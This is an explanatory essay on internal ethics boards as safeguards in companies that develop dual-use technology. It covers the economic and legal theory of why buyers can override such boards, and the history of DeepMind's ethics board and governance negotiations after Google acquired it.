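# Internal ethics boards as safeguards in companies that develop dual-use technology

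## What an internal ethics board is and what it is supposed to prevent

An internal ethics board is a standing body that a company sets up to judge whether its research, products or contracts are acceptable. Some or all of the members may be outsiders, but the company usually pays for the board. When Google bought the London artificial intelligence (AI) lab DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to establish such a board to prevent abuse of the lab's technology, as Efrati reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014). Twelve years later, Google was among eight companies that agreed to put their AI on the US military's classified networks "for lawful operational use", in the words of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

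Internal ethics boards are a form of self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules, singly or through an industry body. They matter most for uses that the law permits. The law already bars a company from shipping nerve gas to a terrorist group, but the company may well want a board to rule on a legal, profitable contract that some of its staff think is wrong. Sofia Liguori, for example, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined to work on electrical grids, stopped work the day after Google announced its classified contract in April 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned that October.

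### Dual-use technology

In the narrow sense used in export law, dual-use technology is technology that serves both civilian and military ends. *Dual use export controls*, in the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, defines dual-use items as items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". The EU regulation lists the items that exporters need permission to sell abroad, among them nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation systems. Unlisted items also need permission if they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Many dual-use items are ordinary. *What is dual use technology or equipment?* (2024), a North Dakota State University page for its researchers, includes drones, chemicals and facial recognition.

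Export controls apply mainly to goods and know-how that cross a border. A company that sells to its own country's armed forces exports nothing, so it has to decide for itself whether to make the sale.

In the broad sense, dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, whoever the user is. The WHO, the United Nations health agency, applies this sense to biology when it defines "dual-use research of concern" as life science research that is intended to be beneficial but might be misapplied to do harm. The broad sense only partly overlaps with the narrow one, which concerns civilian and military uses. Military research helped to produce the internet, and police forces have used equipment meant for war on civilians. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* uses both cases to argue that the narrow sense is about control, since a state can value both civilian and military uses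 as long as it keeps authority over the technology. Large-scale harm can also occur without an army or a weapon. For example, gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as easier spread, could cause a pandemic through a laboratory accident.

The sense of "dual-use" a company adopts affects what its board can do. Unlike a ban on weapons work, a ban on harmful work covers surveillance, but it requires the members to agree on whether a given defence contract is harmful, and they may not.

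Chemistry offers a clear example of the broad sense. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a speaker at a 2021 conference described how a team in his company had adapted its drug-discovery algorithms to propose nerve agents. The output included VX, which is extremely toxic, and thousands of similar structures that were predicted to be more toxic still. The team had only changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and the run took less than six hours. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not whether the proposed substances would be as poisonous as predicted.

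The standard example of dual-use research in biology began as pest control. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 3* describes how Australian researchers, who were developing a contraceptive vaccine to sterilise mice during a mouse plague, inserted a gene called IL-4 into the mousepox virus to boost antibody production. The altered virus killed mice that should have resisted it, and the obvious worry was that someone might do the same to smallpox. The brief notes that even people who accept that research is dual-use often disagree about whether it should have been done, and an ethics board faces the same disagreement.

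Civilian and military AI products can be nearly identical. A general-purpose model that summarizes a company's sales reports can also summarize intelligence reports. The War Department expects its new suppliers' models to help combine data, understand situations and make decisions in the field. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) therefore count information technology as dual-use in both senses.

### What a buyer acquires

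Shareholders own a company, directors set its strategy and oversee its managers, and the managers run it. A buyer usually acquires an AI lab by purchasing its shares. The lab remains a legal entity and keeps its employment contracts, patents, code and debts, but the buyer can now replace its directors. The buyer can instead purchase the lab's assets individually. The lab then transfers its intellectual property to the buyer, and staff move to a new employer, automatically in some countries and by signing new contracts in others. An AI lab's intellectual property includes trained models and trade secrets as well as patents.

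Either way, the result is an acquired lab, a research group whose staff work for a larger company that also owns its intellectual property. The founders go from owners to employees. They can still resign, which may hurt the buyer if their knowledge is hard to replace, but the buyer keeps the code and the patents.

After a company is sold, the buyer decides what its technology is used for, because an owner decides everything that a contract leaves open, a right that economists call residual control. Sellers who want a say after the sale have to write it into the sale agreement (also called a merger agreement). They can ask for a use restriction, a promise that the buyer will not use the technology for a named purpose such as weapons. Enforcing that promise in court requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, which ordinarily only the parties to the contract have. An engineer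 who joined later or a civilian injured by the technology usually cannot sue if the buyer breaks the promise, and neither can an ethics board that the agreement gives no rights.

### Forms of safeguard, from weakest to strongest

The weakest safeguard is a published principle, such as a statement that the company will not build weapons. Managers can rewrite it whenever they like. It restrains them because staff, customers and journalists can embarrass the company when its conduct breaks the principle. A government customer can test that restraint by asking for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the product for anything the law permits. A company that signs one gives up, for that customer, any limits of its own that are stricter than the law. The War Department's phrase "lawful operational use" suggests a similar term, but the phrase comes from a press release and the contract may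 be worded differently.

An advisory board adds people who can object. Its power is only advisory, meaning that management may ignore its opinion. Management may also fail to consult the board, as when Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for Taser-armed drones without asking its board first. An override is a decision by management to go ahead against a board's advice or the company's own promise. When a board is only advisory, an override has no legal consequences.

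Some companies have an internal review that can block projects. A project team must submit its plan and cannot proceed if the reviewers reject it. This can be a strong check on everyone below the top executives, but it is a weak check on the executives who set up the review, because they can change its rules or dissolve it. An internal committee rarely has fully binding power, which is the power to stop or change a decision in a way that management cannot lawfully ignore.

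If the promise is a term in the sale agreement, the buyer cannot drop it alone, and a seller with standing can go to court to enforce it. Courts often award money for a breach, which a rich buyer can treat as the price of breaking the promise, but they can also order a company to stop doing what it promised not to do. This protection can still fail in practice, because the people entitled to complain may by then work for the buyer or have spent the proceeds, and the parties can always agree to amend the contract.

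The most independent form of ethics board is a separate legal entity, such as a trust or a non-profit company, whose directors owe their duties to a stated purpose and do not report to the buyer's managers. Its power depends on what it holds. An entity that owns the patents can refuse a licence, and one that holds the right shares can appoint or remove the company's directors. An entity that has only a contract to give opinions has no more power than an advisory board.

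The order reflects formal strength, but actual influence can differ. Managers who fear losing a respected adviser may take an advisory board more seriously than a clause that nobody can enforce.

### Five questions in the design of a board

The literature on AI ethics boards sorts the choices that a company faces under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

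An ethics board's responsibilities determine which cases its members see. A board can advise directors and executives on strategy, including research priorities, acquisitions and partnerships with armed forces. This lets it raise concerns before the company has spent money or signed anything. A board can instead oversee development and release, which matters because a developer cannot recall published findings or a model that anyone can download. Other boards concentrate on extreme risks or interpret the company's principles, since words like "harm" and "weapon" mean little until someone applies them to a case. The most far-reaching option is to let the board choose some of the company's directors, because directors can dismiss managers. Gaps between these roles matter for dual-use work because a board that reviews new models may never see a contract to supply an old one to an army.

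The choice of legal structure is mostly a trade-off between information and independence. Employees on an internal committee know whom to ask and hear about projects early. But their jobs depend on the people they may have to contradict, and senior managers can disband the committee at will. A board in a separate entity can hold the company to a contract, speak more freely and make the company's commitment more credible to outsiders. It could also serve several companies. But its members learn less about projects, and learn it later, and few companies want to be bound this way. An independent body may also work under a contract that the public never sees.

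A company can let its directors pick the first members or appoint a formation committee, which takes longer but is less likely to produce a board that collapses under protest. If the board then chooses its own successors, the company cannot slowly fill it with friends. Members also need protection against removal, because they are not independent if management can drop them over an unwelcome opinion. Existing AI boards have had between 5 and 22 members. Larger boards can take more cases and cover more kinds of expertise, while smaller ones find it easier to agree. Time commitments and pay also vary widely. Axon's members had two official meetings a year and received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. With more hours, members can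 examine each case more closely, but good candidates tend to have other jobs.

Rules for making decisions may look like formalities, but they can determine outcomes. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the board will tend not to act, which usually lets a project proceed. If only the company can call a meeting, it can keep the board from meeting. Meta's Oversight Board has required eight weeks' notice for an ordinary in-person meeting and two days for a remote one, and a procurement deal could close within eight weeks. It also matters whether the board's decisions can be enforced. Rights attached to a special class of shares are generally easier to enforce than a contractual promise, for which a court may award only compensation. One compromise is to let the company's directors override the board, but only by a majority as large as the board's own. Members without legal power can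 still publish their opinion or resign, and employees and shareholders may then press the company on the issue.

An ethics board needs money, information and outside help. Direct funding by the company is simple but gives the company influence over the board. Paying several years' funding into a trust in advance reduces that influence. Information is harder to secure. Managers can leave things out or bury them in long documents, and whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. Internal auditors and outside assessors are probably the least biased sources, but a careful board checks its sources against one another. When contracts are classified, members without a security clearance cannot lawfully see the details of how the military uses the product. A budget for lawyers, auditors or academic testers helps a board that lacks time or expertise, though their work may duplicate what the company has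 already commissioned.

### When a safeguard constrains a company

A safeguard constrains a company if it stops or changes a use that the company would otherwise have chosen. For example, a board constrains the company when it gets targeting removed from a drone contract, even if the contract goes ahead. A principle that keeps sales staff from drafting a bid also constrains the company, although hardly anyone could prove it. A board does not constrain the company when it rejects a project that managers have already dropped for lack of customers.

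It is difficult to establish what a company would have done without the safeguard. Good evidence dates from before the safeguard came into play, such as a draft bid, a customer's priced offer, or minutes recording what the executives wanted. Without such evidence, a refusal is ambiguous. For example, the German broadcaster DW reported that the 2026 agreements on classified networks left out Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up business that its rivals took, so its limits held under real pressure. It is less clear whether a rule held back managers who wanted to sign, or whether the managers never wanted to sign on those terms. Only in the first case would a safeguard have constrained the company. The military got its AI from other suppliers, but the test covers only whether a safeguard constrains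 the company, not whether it prevents the use altogether.

### Why successes are hard to see

When a board stops a project, outsiders usually see nothing. There is no product, no victim and no resignation in protest, and the company has reasons to keep quiet, such as confidentiality and the wish to sell that customer something else. When the company overrides the board, it leaves traces such as a contract, a product, or angry members who resign and talk to the press. Liguori's resignation, for example, brought new press coverage of a contract that Google had announced six months earlier.

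This can be very misleading. Suppose, for example, that two companies each consider 100 objectionable projects that they would pursue if they had no ethics board.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the board stops | 80 | 20 |
| Projects that go ahead | 20 | 80 |
| Stopped projects that become public | 1 in 40 | 1 in 10 |
| Continued projects that become public | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
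| What outsiders see | 2 successes, 10 scandals | 2 successes, 10 scandals |

If Company A's board works four times out of five and Company B's fails four times out of five, the two companies can still have identical public records. Outsiders cannot tell the boards apart by counting scandals, because they do not know how likely each kind of outcome is to become public.

Secrecy also hides failures. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Guardian repeatedly asked about DeepMind's ethics board after the company's 2014 sale, but DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the board was preventing abuses or had never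 convened.

A single well-documented scandal in which a company overrode a safeguard proves that safeguards of that type can fail. The details often show how, including who had the power to act, what they knew and when they knew it. Estimating how often safeguards fail would require a complete list of the decisions that came before a board, or a sample chosen without regard to their outcomes, together with some record of what management had planned to do.

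## Why a buyer can undo its promise: economic and legal theory

Nobody has a complete list of cases in which companies overrode their ethics boards, but economists and lawyers have worked out when an owner has both the power and a reason to break a promise. They had coal mines, airlines and polluting factories in mind, so some of their results need adjusting before they apply to an acquired lab.

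### Incomplete contracts and residual control

In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart wondered why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the cost of writing contracts. Listing every right over an asset is expensive, so a contract grants specific rights and leaves the owner with the rest, known as residual control. When the firm is sold, residual control passes to the buyer.

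Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long contract for pure coal. "Pure" is hard to define in advance because coal can contain many impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, they could have ordered its manager to dig low-ash coal and replaced a manager who refused.

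In a contract, "weapons" is as hard to define in advance as "pure" is for coal. A sale agreement might forbid the buyer to use a lab's technology for weapons, and ten years later an army might want to use it to sort surveillance images by urgency. If the agreement does not cover that use, the buyer, as owner, decides whether to allow it. Better drafting helps with the uses that the lawyers can imagine, but a general-purpose technology will probably also have many unforeseen uses.

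Ownership also gives power over people. A customer of an independent lab can only stop dealing with the whole lab, but Hart and Moore (1990) pointed out in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that an owner can fire workers selectively, including the firm's former owner. The buyer of a lab can therefore dismiss the one founder who objects to a contract and keep the rest of the team.

This power is weaker when the founder is indispensable. Hart notes that buying the mine would be worth little if nobody else could run it, because the manager could demand a huge raise for changing the coal. A young research group may well depend on a few people in this way. But firms tend to standardize their work as they mature, until no individual's knowledge matters much. The founders' leverage is therefore greatest around the time of the sale, which is a reason to get binding terms into the agreement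 rather than rely on influence later.

The formal models make the strong assumptions that both sides can see what the contract left out, have enough money to bargain over it, and always reach an efficient deal. The loss comes before the bargaining, when people who expect to depend on someone else's decisions put less into the relationship. A mine manager who needs the new owner's permission to try an idea has less reason to come up with one. The models also assume that no contract can fully specify such efforts. They describe how two parties divide their gains, so they are little help in analyzing what happens to a civilian whom neither party represents.

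The best-known theoretical objection comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that a clever enough contract can achieve what ownership does. In their scheme, the mine manager announces her costs, and the plant either pays according to a formula or challenges the figure. If the plant challenges it, she must pay a large fine to a third party, and is then offered a price for her coal halfway between her figure and the plant's lower one. If she accepts, she must have lied, because she would lose money at her stated cost, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the challenge was wrong and the plant pays a fine of its own. Knowing this, she tells the truth from the start. Eighteen years after the scheme was published, Hart replied that he knew of no real contract that used it. He concluded that people are not fully rational, and began to rebuild the theory on that basis.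 The dispute does not overturn the observation that owners decide matters their contracts leave out, but economists have not agreed on why contracts leave out so much.

### Promises that nobody wrote down

Staff often rely on unwritten understandings, for example that their lab does not do military work. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that a takeover can be profitable because it lets a new owner break such understandings. A company cannot write down everything it expects of its workers and suppliers, so it makes implicit promises, such as lifetime employment for people who learn skills that only it needs. To make these promises believable, shareholders appoint managers who keep their word even when it is costly, and make those managers hard to remove. If a promise later becomes a burden, a raider can buy the company against the managers' wishes,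 dismiss them and drop the promise.

A raider can gain a great deal by breaking a small promise. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm with sales of $100 a year that spends $70 on wages and $20 on materials, leaving $10 in profit. Investors value it at $100. If managers loyal to the staff overpay them by 5 percent, profits fall by $3.50 and the firm loses 35 percent of its value. It would lose only 25 percent if the managers put half of its profits into projects worth half their cost. By the same arithmetic, a lab that turns down a modest amount of defence revenue each year may be giving up a large share of its market value.

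The theory requires the takeover to be hostile and unexpected, since workers who saw it coming would never have trusted the promises. Shleifer and Summers warn against applying it to friendly acquisitions, and the founders of a private lab usually sell willingly. The theory applies better to the period after the sale, when the executives who made a promise leave and their successors feel no loyalty to it.

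Bengt Holmström, in a comment printed with the chapter, doubted that shareholders would need a raider. If they can choose trustworthy managers, they can also replace them once the promises become expensive, and keep the whole gain. He suspected that managers are as self-interested as everyone else and treat workers well because it makes their own lives comfortable. A raider with a reputation for toughness can bargain harder. If Holmström is right, a company's restraint towards its researchers lasts only as long as they can make trouble for its managers.

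Sale agreements partly test whether the people who sell companies feel bound by implicit promises, because sellers who did would presumably ask the buyer to honour them. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examined 105 purchases of US public companies by private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all in states whose laws let directors consider the interests of workers and communities. In 95 percent of cases, the sellers obtained no limits on firing. Critics objected that most of these deals predated the recent enthusiasm for corporate purpose. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2023) therefore examined all 122 acquisitions of US public companies worth over $1 billion announced between April 2020 and March 2022. None contained a firm commitment to keep employees or any protection for the environment. About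 8 percent included a pledge about the location of a headquarters.

Only one of the 122 agreements had anything resembling an ethical mission. The buyer of Tegna, a media company, said it intended to run the business broadly in line with Tegna's purpose of serving its communities, and promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain certain programs. Bebchuk and his co-authors consider that standard extremely difficult to enforce. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2023) similarly concludes that Twitter's leaders, when they sold the company, did not protect the mission statements and values it had professed for years.

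These results count against the idea that sellers can be trusted to look after everyone else, but they are weaker evidence about founders. The executives of a public company negotiate with other people's money and often get paid for closing the deal, whereas founders who own much of their lab can accept a lower price in return for a promise they care about. DeepMind's sale was very unusual in producing an agreement to set up an ethics board.

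### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) considers a company whose shareholders care about harm as well as money. The company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 worth of pollution. A shareholder who counts each dollar of damage as at least 84 cents of personal loss would vote for the clean option. A bidder who cares only about money then offers, say, $110 for the whole company, and announces that if the bid succeeds, any holdouts will be forced to sell at a price that values the company at $105. If the bid fails, a small shareholder who accepted has sold at $110 and can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, $110 is still better than $105. Each shareholder also knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, and so feels hardly any responsibility for it. They all sell, including those who would have voted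 against pollution, and the bidder makes $40 by choosing the polluting option.

Nobody profits from buying a dirty company and making it clean, because the buyer would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency of clean companies to turn dirty an "amoral drift".

The drift depends on the assumption that people feel responsible only for choices that they personally decide, and feel neither guilt nor satisfaction afterwards. Shareholders who asked themselves what would happen if everybody sold would behave differently, and if they cared enough they could block every harmful bid. Hart and Zingales themselves also raise a legal objection. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to offer holdouts a much lower price. Many companies also have "poison pills", which make a takeover very expensive without the directors' approval and so effectively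 force a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think that some drift remains, because many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

The founders of a small lab know that their signatures decide the sale, so they cannot feel as little responsibility for it as one shareholder among many might. The drift is more likely at the parent company, where thousands of people own shares and none of them decides on a particular military contract. Even there, the threat of a takeover does not fully explain the drift. Google's founders kept voting control through a special class of shares, so a hostile bidder could not have forced the company to change its policies.

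Hart and Zingales also review ways founders might protect their wishes, and are not very hopeful about most of them. A corporate charter cannot describe every future choice, and courts might refuse to uphold one that most shareholders want to change. A mission statement is even vaguer, and judges already give directors wide freedom in business decisions. A board of like-minded people who pick their own successors works well in charities, but in a business it also protects incompetent managers. Giving a charitable foundation a large block of shares, as the brewer Carlsberg has done, looks more promising. Hart and Zingales prefer shareholder votes on major ethical questions, but these would not protect a wholly owned lab, which has only one shareholder.

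### When an override pays

A simple inequality combines these arguments. Management overrides its board, or its own promise, if

G + S > pR + C

where G is the gain from the disputed use and S is the cost that a government can impose on the company for refusing. On the other side, p is the chance that the override becomes public, R is the loss of staff and reputation if it does, and C is the damages that somebody can actually enforce. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, with R fixed at 300. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

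| Situation | G + S | pR + C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board, even chance of exposure (p = 0.5) | 200 | 150 | Management overrides |
| Compulsory disclosure (p = 1) | 200 | 300 | Board prevails |
| Government threat (S = 150) | 350 | 300 | Management overrides |
| Enforceable damages (C = 100) | 350 | 400 | Board prevails |

In the first row, the board would have prevailed if the chance of exposure had been above two in three. After the government makes its threat, publicity alone is not enough for the board to prevail, even if exposure is certain. An AI company is in this position when its reputation is its only protection and the Pentagon threatens to punish it for refusing.

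Secrecy around classified work can undo all of these protections. If classification cuts the chance of exposure in the last row from 1 to 0.1, the expected loss of staff and reputation falls from 300 to 30. The right-hand side drops to 130, and management would override the board even without a government threat. Expected damages also fall, because people cannot sue over a breach they do not know about. If those entitled to sue also have a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected damages are only 10 and the total is 40. Board members with security clearances could see the problem but could not lawfully tell the public.

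The existence of a classified contract is sometimes public. The War Department announced its 2026 agreements in a press release, but outsiders cannot see how the military uses the models. A promise to sign no classified contracts is therefore much easier to police than a promise that the technology will never select targets.

Competition also affects G, and it can make good behaviour cheaper, although people often assume that it drives good behaviour out. Hart and Zingales describe such a case. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $5 each by a dirty method or at $8 each by a clean one. At a market price of $10, staying clean costs the owners $300 in profit. If rivals push the price down to $6, the clean factory has to close, but the owners give up only the $100 that the dirty method would have earned. The result can easily reverse if managers and workers care about keeping the company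 alive. A company that refuses may also lose the business to a less careful rival, a form of the free-rider problem that industry-wide rules are meant to solve.

The inequality leaves out conscience and assumes that managers know the numbers. Executives may underestimate their staff's anger or believe a government's bluff. The inequality is most useful for identifying which quantity a proposed safeguard would change.

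### Whom the directors serve

An acquired lab usually gains no legal independence from its buyer by remaining a separate company with its own directors. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders. Before Panhandle spun off Anadarko as an independent company, the two had changed contracts between them in Panhandle's favour. The court found that Anadarko's directors owed no duty to the people who were going to receive its shares but did not yet own them. A subsidiary's directors must still obey the law, and creditors have claims if it becomes insolvent. But directors could not use a duty to the lab's original mission to justify turning down a lawful, profitable contract that the parent wanted.

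In British law, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members as a whole, and to have regard to employees, the community and the environment while doing so. The members are the shareholders, and a wholly owned subsidiary has only one, its parent. Outsiders cannot sue a director for giving the community too little weight. The parent can also replace the directors and rewrite the subsidiary's constitution. A company may entrench a clause to make it harder to change, but the members can still remove it by unanimous agreement, which a sole shareholder can give alone. To prevent this, the sellers would have to leave at least one share with suitable rights in somebody else's hands.

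### Who can enforce a promise

The sellers can normally sue if the buyer breaks the sale agreement, and a Delaware case from March 2026 shows what they can win. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus up to $250 million if later revenue was high enough. Krafton had promised that the two founders and the chief executive would keep operational control. As Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger recount in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Krafton's forecasts then pointed to an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton fired all three and took over the studio. The court gave the chief executive his job and authority back, barred Krafton from using the studio's board to get around him, and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days. It left damages to be decided later.

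This is good evidence that a court can make a rich buyer keep a promise about control, rather than only pay damages for breaking it. But the sellers had unusual advantages. The agreement listed the decisions they would control and provided for a court order to enforce that control. They worked inside the studio and learned of the breach immediately. They also had a great deal of money at stake, and a representative, Fortis Advisors, to sue for the former shareholders. By contrast, lab founders who had already been paid in full would be suing their own employer, at their own expense, over harm to strangers.

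Outsiders can rarely enforce a buyer's promises. All 122 agreements in the pandemic study denied them this right, even for promises made for their benefit. Standing, the right to sue, also became an issue when the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's sued its parent. After reviewing the Krafton ruling and two others, the law firm Cadwalader concluded that Delaware's judges also enforce "the constraints and gaps" that the parties accept. If an agreement doesn't say who may sue, a judge is therefore unlikely to add that term.

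Even a well-drafted promise lasts only as long as the parties want it to, because they can agree to amend their contract. Efficient bargaining, which the economists treat as a virtue, makes the promise weaker here. If a forbidden use is worth $200 million to the buyer and the sellers would give up their objection for $40 million, both sides gain from a deal, and the people whom the technology might harm have no part in the negotiation. The option of such a deal also limits C. In the last row of the table, a buyer who can purchase a waiver for 40 no longer risks damages of 100, so the right-hand side falls from 400 to 340 and the override is profitable again.

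One remedy is to give the right to enforce the buyer's promise to somebody who cannot sell that right, such as a trust whose purposes forbid a waiver. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows the parties to let an outsider enforce a term. Once the outsider has accepted the term, the parties generally cannot remove it without the outsider's consent. The contract can exclude this protection, so the sellers have to insist on it before they sign.

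### What a board can still change

An advisory board, which cannot forbid anything, can still change the quantities in the inequality. If its members would resign in public protest, they might raise the chance of exposure in the first row of the table from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected loss would then be 210, just above the gain of 200, and management would back down. But the board could not offset the government's threat of 150, which together with the gain comes to 350, more than the 300 that management would lose if exposure were certain. An advisory board is therefore most likely to matter when the gain and the expected loss are close.

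A board can also tell managers, before they sign a contract, how many engineers would leave over it. Managers who have never asked may badly underestimate the number. The board may find a version of the project that keeps most of the revenue without the objectionable part. Its review also takes time, which gives opponents a chance to organize and lowers G if the customer needs an answer quickly. But a government can use that delay against the company by setting a deadline.

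A written record makes a later lawsuit more dangerous for the buyer. In the Krafton case, the judge relied on the chief executive's conversations with an AI chatbot to establish his motives. The company's own lawyers had already warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the payment. Minutes in which a board explains why a contract would break a promise could also help a judge establish motive. But managers who foresee this may stop writing things down or stop consulting the board. Krafton's chief executive admitted that he had deleted some of the relevant logs.

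A board may also affect the managers' consciences. If people care about harm mainly when they feel responsible for it, as Hart and Zingales assume, requiring a named executive to put any rejection of the board's advice in writing makes that feeling harder to avoid. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half of the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another, between 10 and 25 percent of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. These situations are very different from approving a defence contract, but executives who dislike such decisions may also prefer a board that never meets.

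## DeepMind under Google, 2014 to 2021: the attempt to build independent oversight

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task a person can, and they thought it might be dangerous. They sold the company to Google in 2014 and spent much of the next seven years trying to regain some control over it. This attempt is better documented than any other by an acquired lab, though much of the record comes from one side of the negotiations or from anonymous sources.

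### What Google promised in 2014

Metz and colleagues reported in the New York Times (*Ego, Fear and Money*, 2023) that Google offered $650 million for DeepMind, while Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered its founders a bigger personal payout. The founders wanted a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Zuckerberg refused these conditions, but Google accepted them and bought the company. The founders apparently gave up money to get these commitments, which executives who sell public companies almost never do.

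The contract is not public, and some of its reported terms are better supported than others. The weapons promise is the best supported, because Hassabis, a party to the deal, has said on the record that the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes the statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis's wording plainly covers surveillance by spy agencies, but it is less clear whether it covers police searches of camera footage.

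Several accounts agree that Google accepted an ethics board, but they describe it somewhat differently. *Machine learning*, an Economist article from about the time of the sale, says the founders had asked for a board to consider "the appropriate use of machine learning in its products", meaning Google's products. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, describes it in an interview, *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, as a committee that would safeguard the AI and be separate from Google's corporate leadership. A board with the first remit could have had a say over search and advertising, while one with the second might have seen only DeepMind's own output.

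*DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, made the boldest claim about the board's powers. It described a document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which, according to an unnamed source, gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. Another unnamed source said all three founders sat on that board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and nobody has published it. Futurism's summary noted that some of the article's anonymous sources also doubted that DeepMind would ever build AGI, in which case the board would never use this power.

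Even if the source described the agreement accurately, somebody would have to decide when a program counted as AGI. The term is hard to define, and Google would have had reason to argue that a profitable system fell short of it. The agreement also seems not to have covered ordinary software, such as an image classifier that an army could use to pick targets. Only the weapons promise covered that use, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside the deal could enforce it. Google has since signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work.

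### One meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind would not tell The Guardian whether the ethics board had ever officially met. The board had met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Hassabis attended with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, Eric Schmidt, its chairman, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk left thinking the board was worthless, according to one of his aides.

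The board's membership explains much of its failure. Musk had invested in DeepMind and had tried to arrange his own purchase of the company to keep it from Google. In December 2015, four months after the meeting, he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Hoffman was among its first backers. Google could hardly show unpublished research to people funding a competitor. Few prominent people took the risks of AGI seriously in 2015, and those who did tended to have money in the field or plans to enter it. Hospital ethicists would have had no such conflict, but they would have struggled to follow the research.

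There is also no sign that the board's members had a decision to make. They had a general worry about a technology that did not yet exist, and the board broke up before anyone brought it a case. Ruling on contracts or releases would have given them a reason to meet again whenever a new one came up.

In January 2016 Hassabis said that the ethics board was "progressing very well". Its only meeting had been five months earlier, and two of the people who attended had since supported a rival lab. Hassabis may have been thinking of the plans to replace the board, which were already under discussion or soon would be. Outsiders had no way of knowing that, so anyone who relied on his remark would have supposed that a working board was overseeing DeepMind.

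### A board of nine directors

Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), excerpted in the magazine Colossus, is the main source for what the founders tried next. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so his account is good evidence of what DeepMind wanted but weaker evidence of why Google refused. He places the secret campaign, which its organisers called Project Mario, between 2016 and 2019.

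Google reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google. That made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate company. DeepMind's founders proposed a board of nine directors for it, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent.

A majority of the nine directors was five, so neither Alphabet nor DeepMind could have won a vote without two of the three independents. This was a far more serious proposal than the board that met at SpaceX, because the nine would have been company directors, with power over managers and contracts. But if Alphabet had remained the sole shareholder with the usual rights, it could have dismissed the other six whenever it lost an important vote. The plan would have protected DeepMind only if Alphabet had also given up that right. And since the independents would have settled every dispute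 between the two sides, whoever chose them would have had most of the power.

By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that is drafted before the full contract and is usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. He was telling the public that Google would become an "AI-first" company. Under the term sheet, some of the best AI researchers in the group would have answered to a board on which his side held only a third of the seats, an arrangement that a manager in his position could dislike even if he cared about safety.

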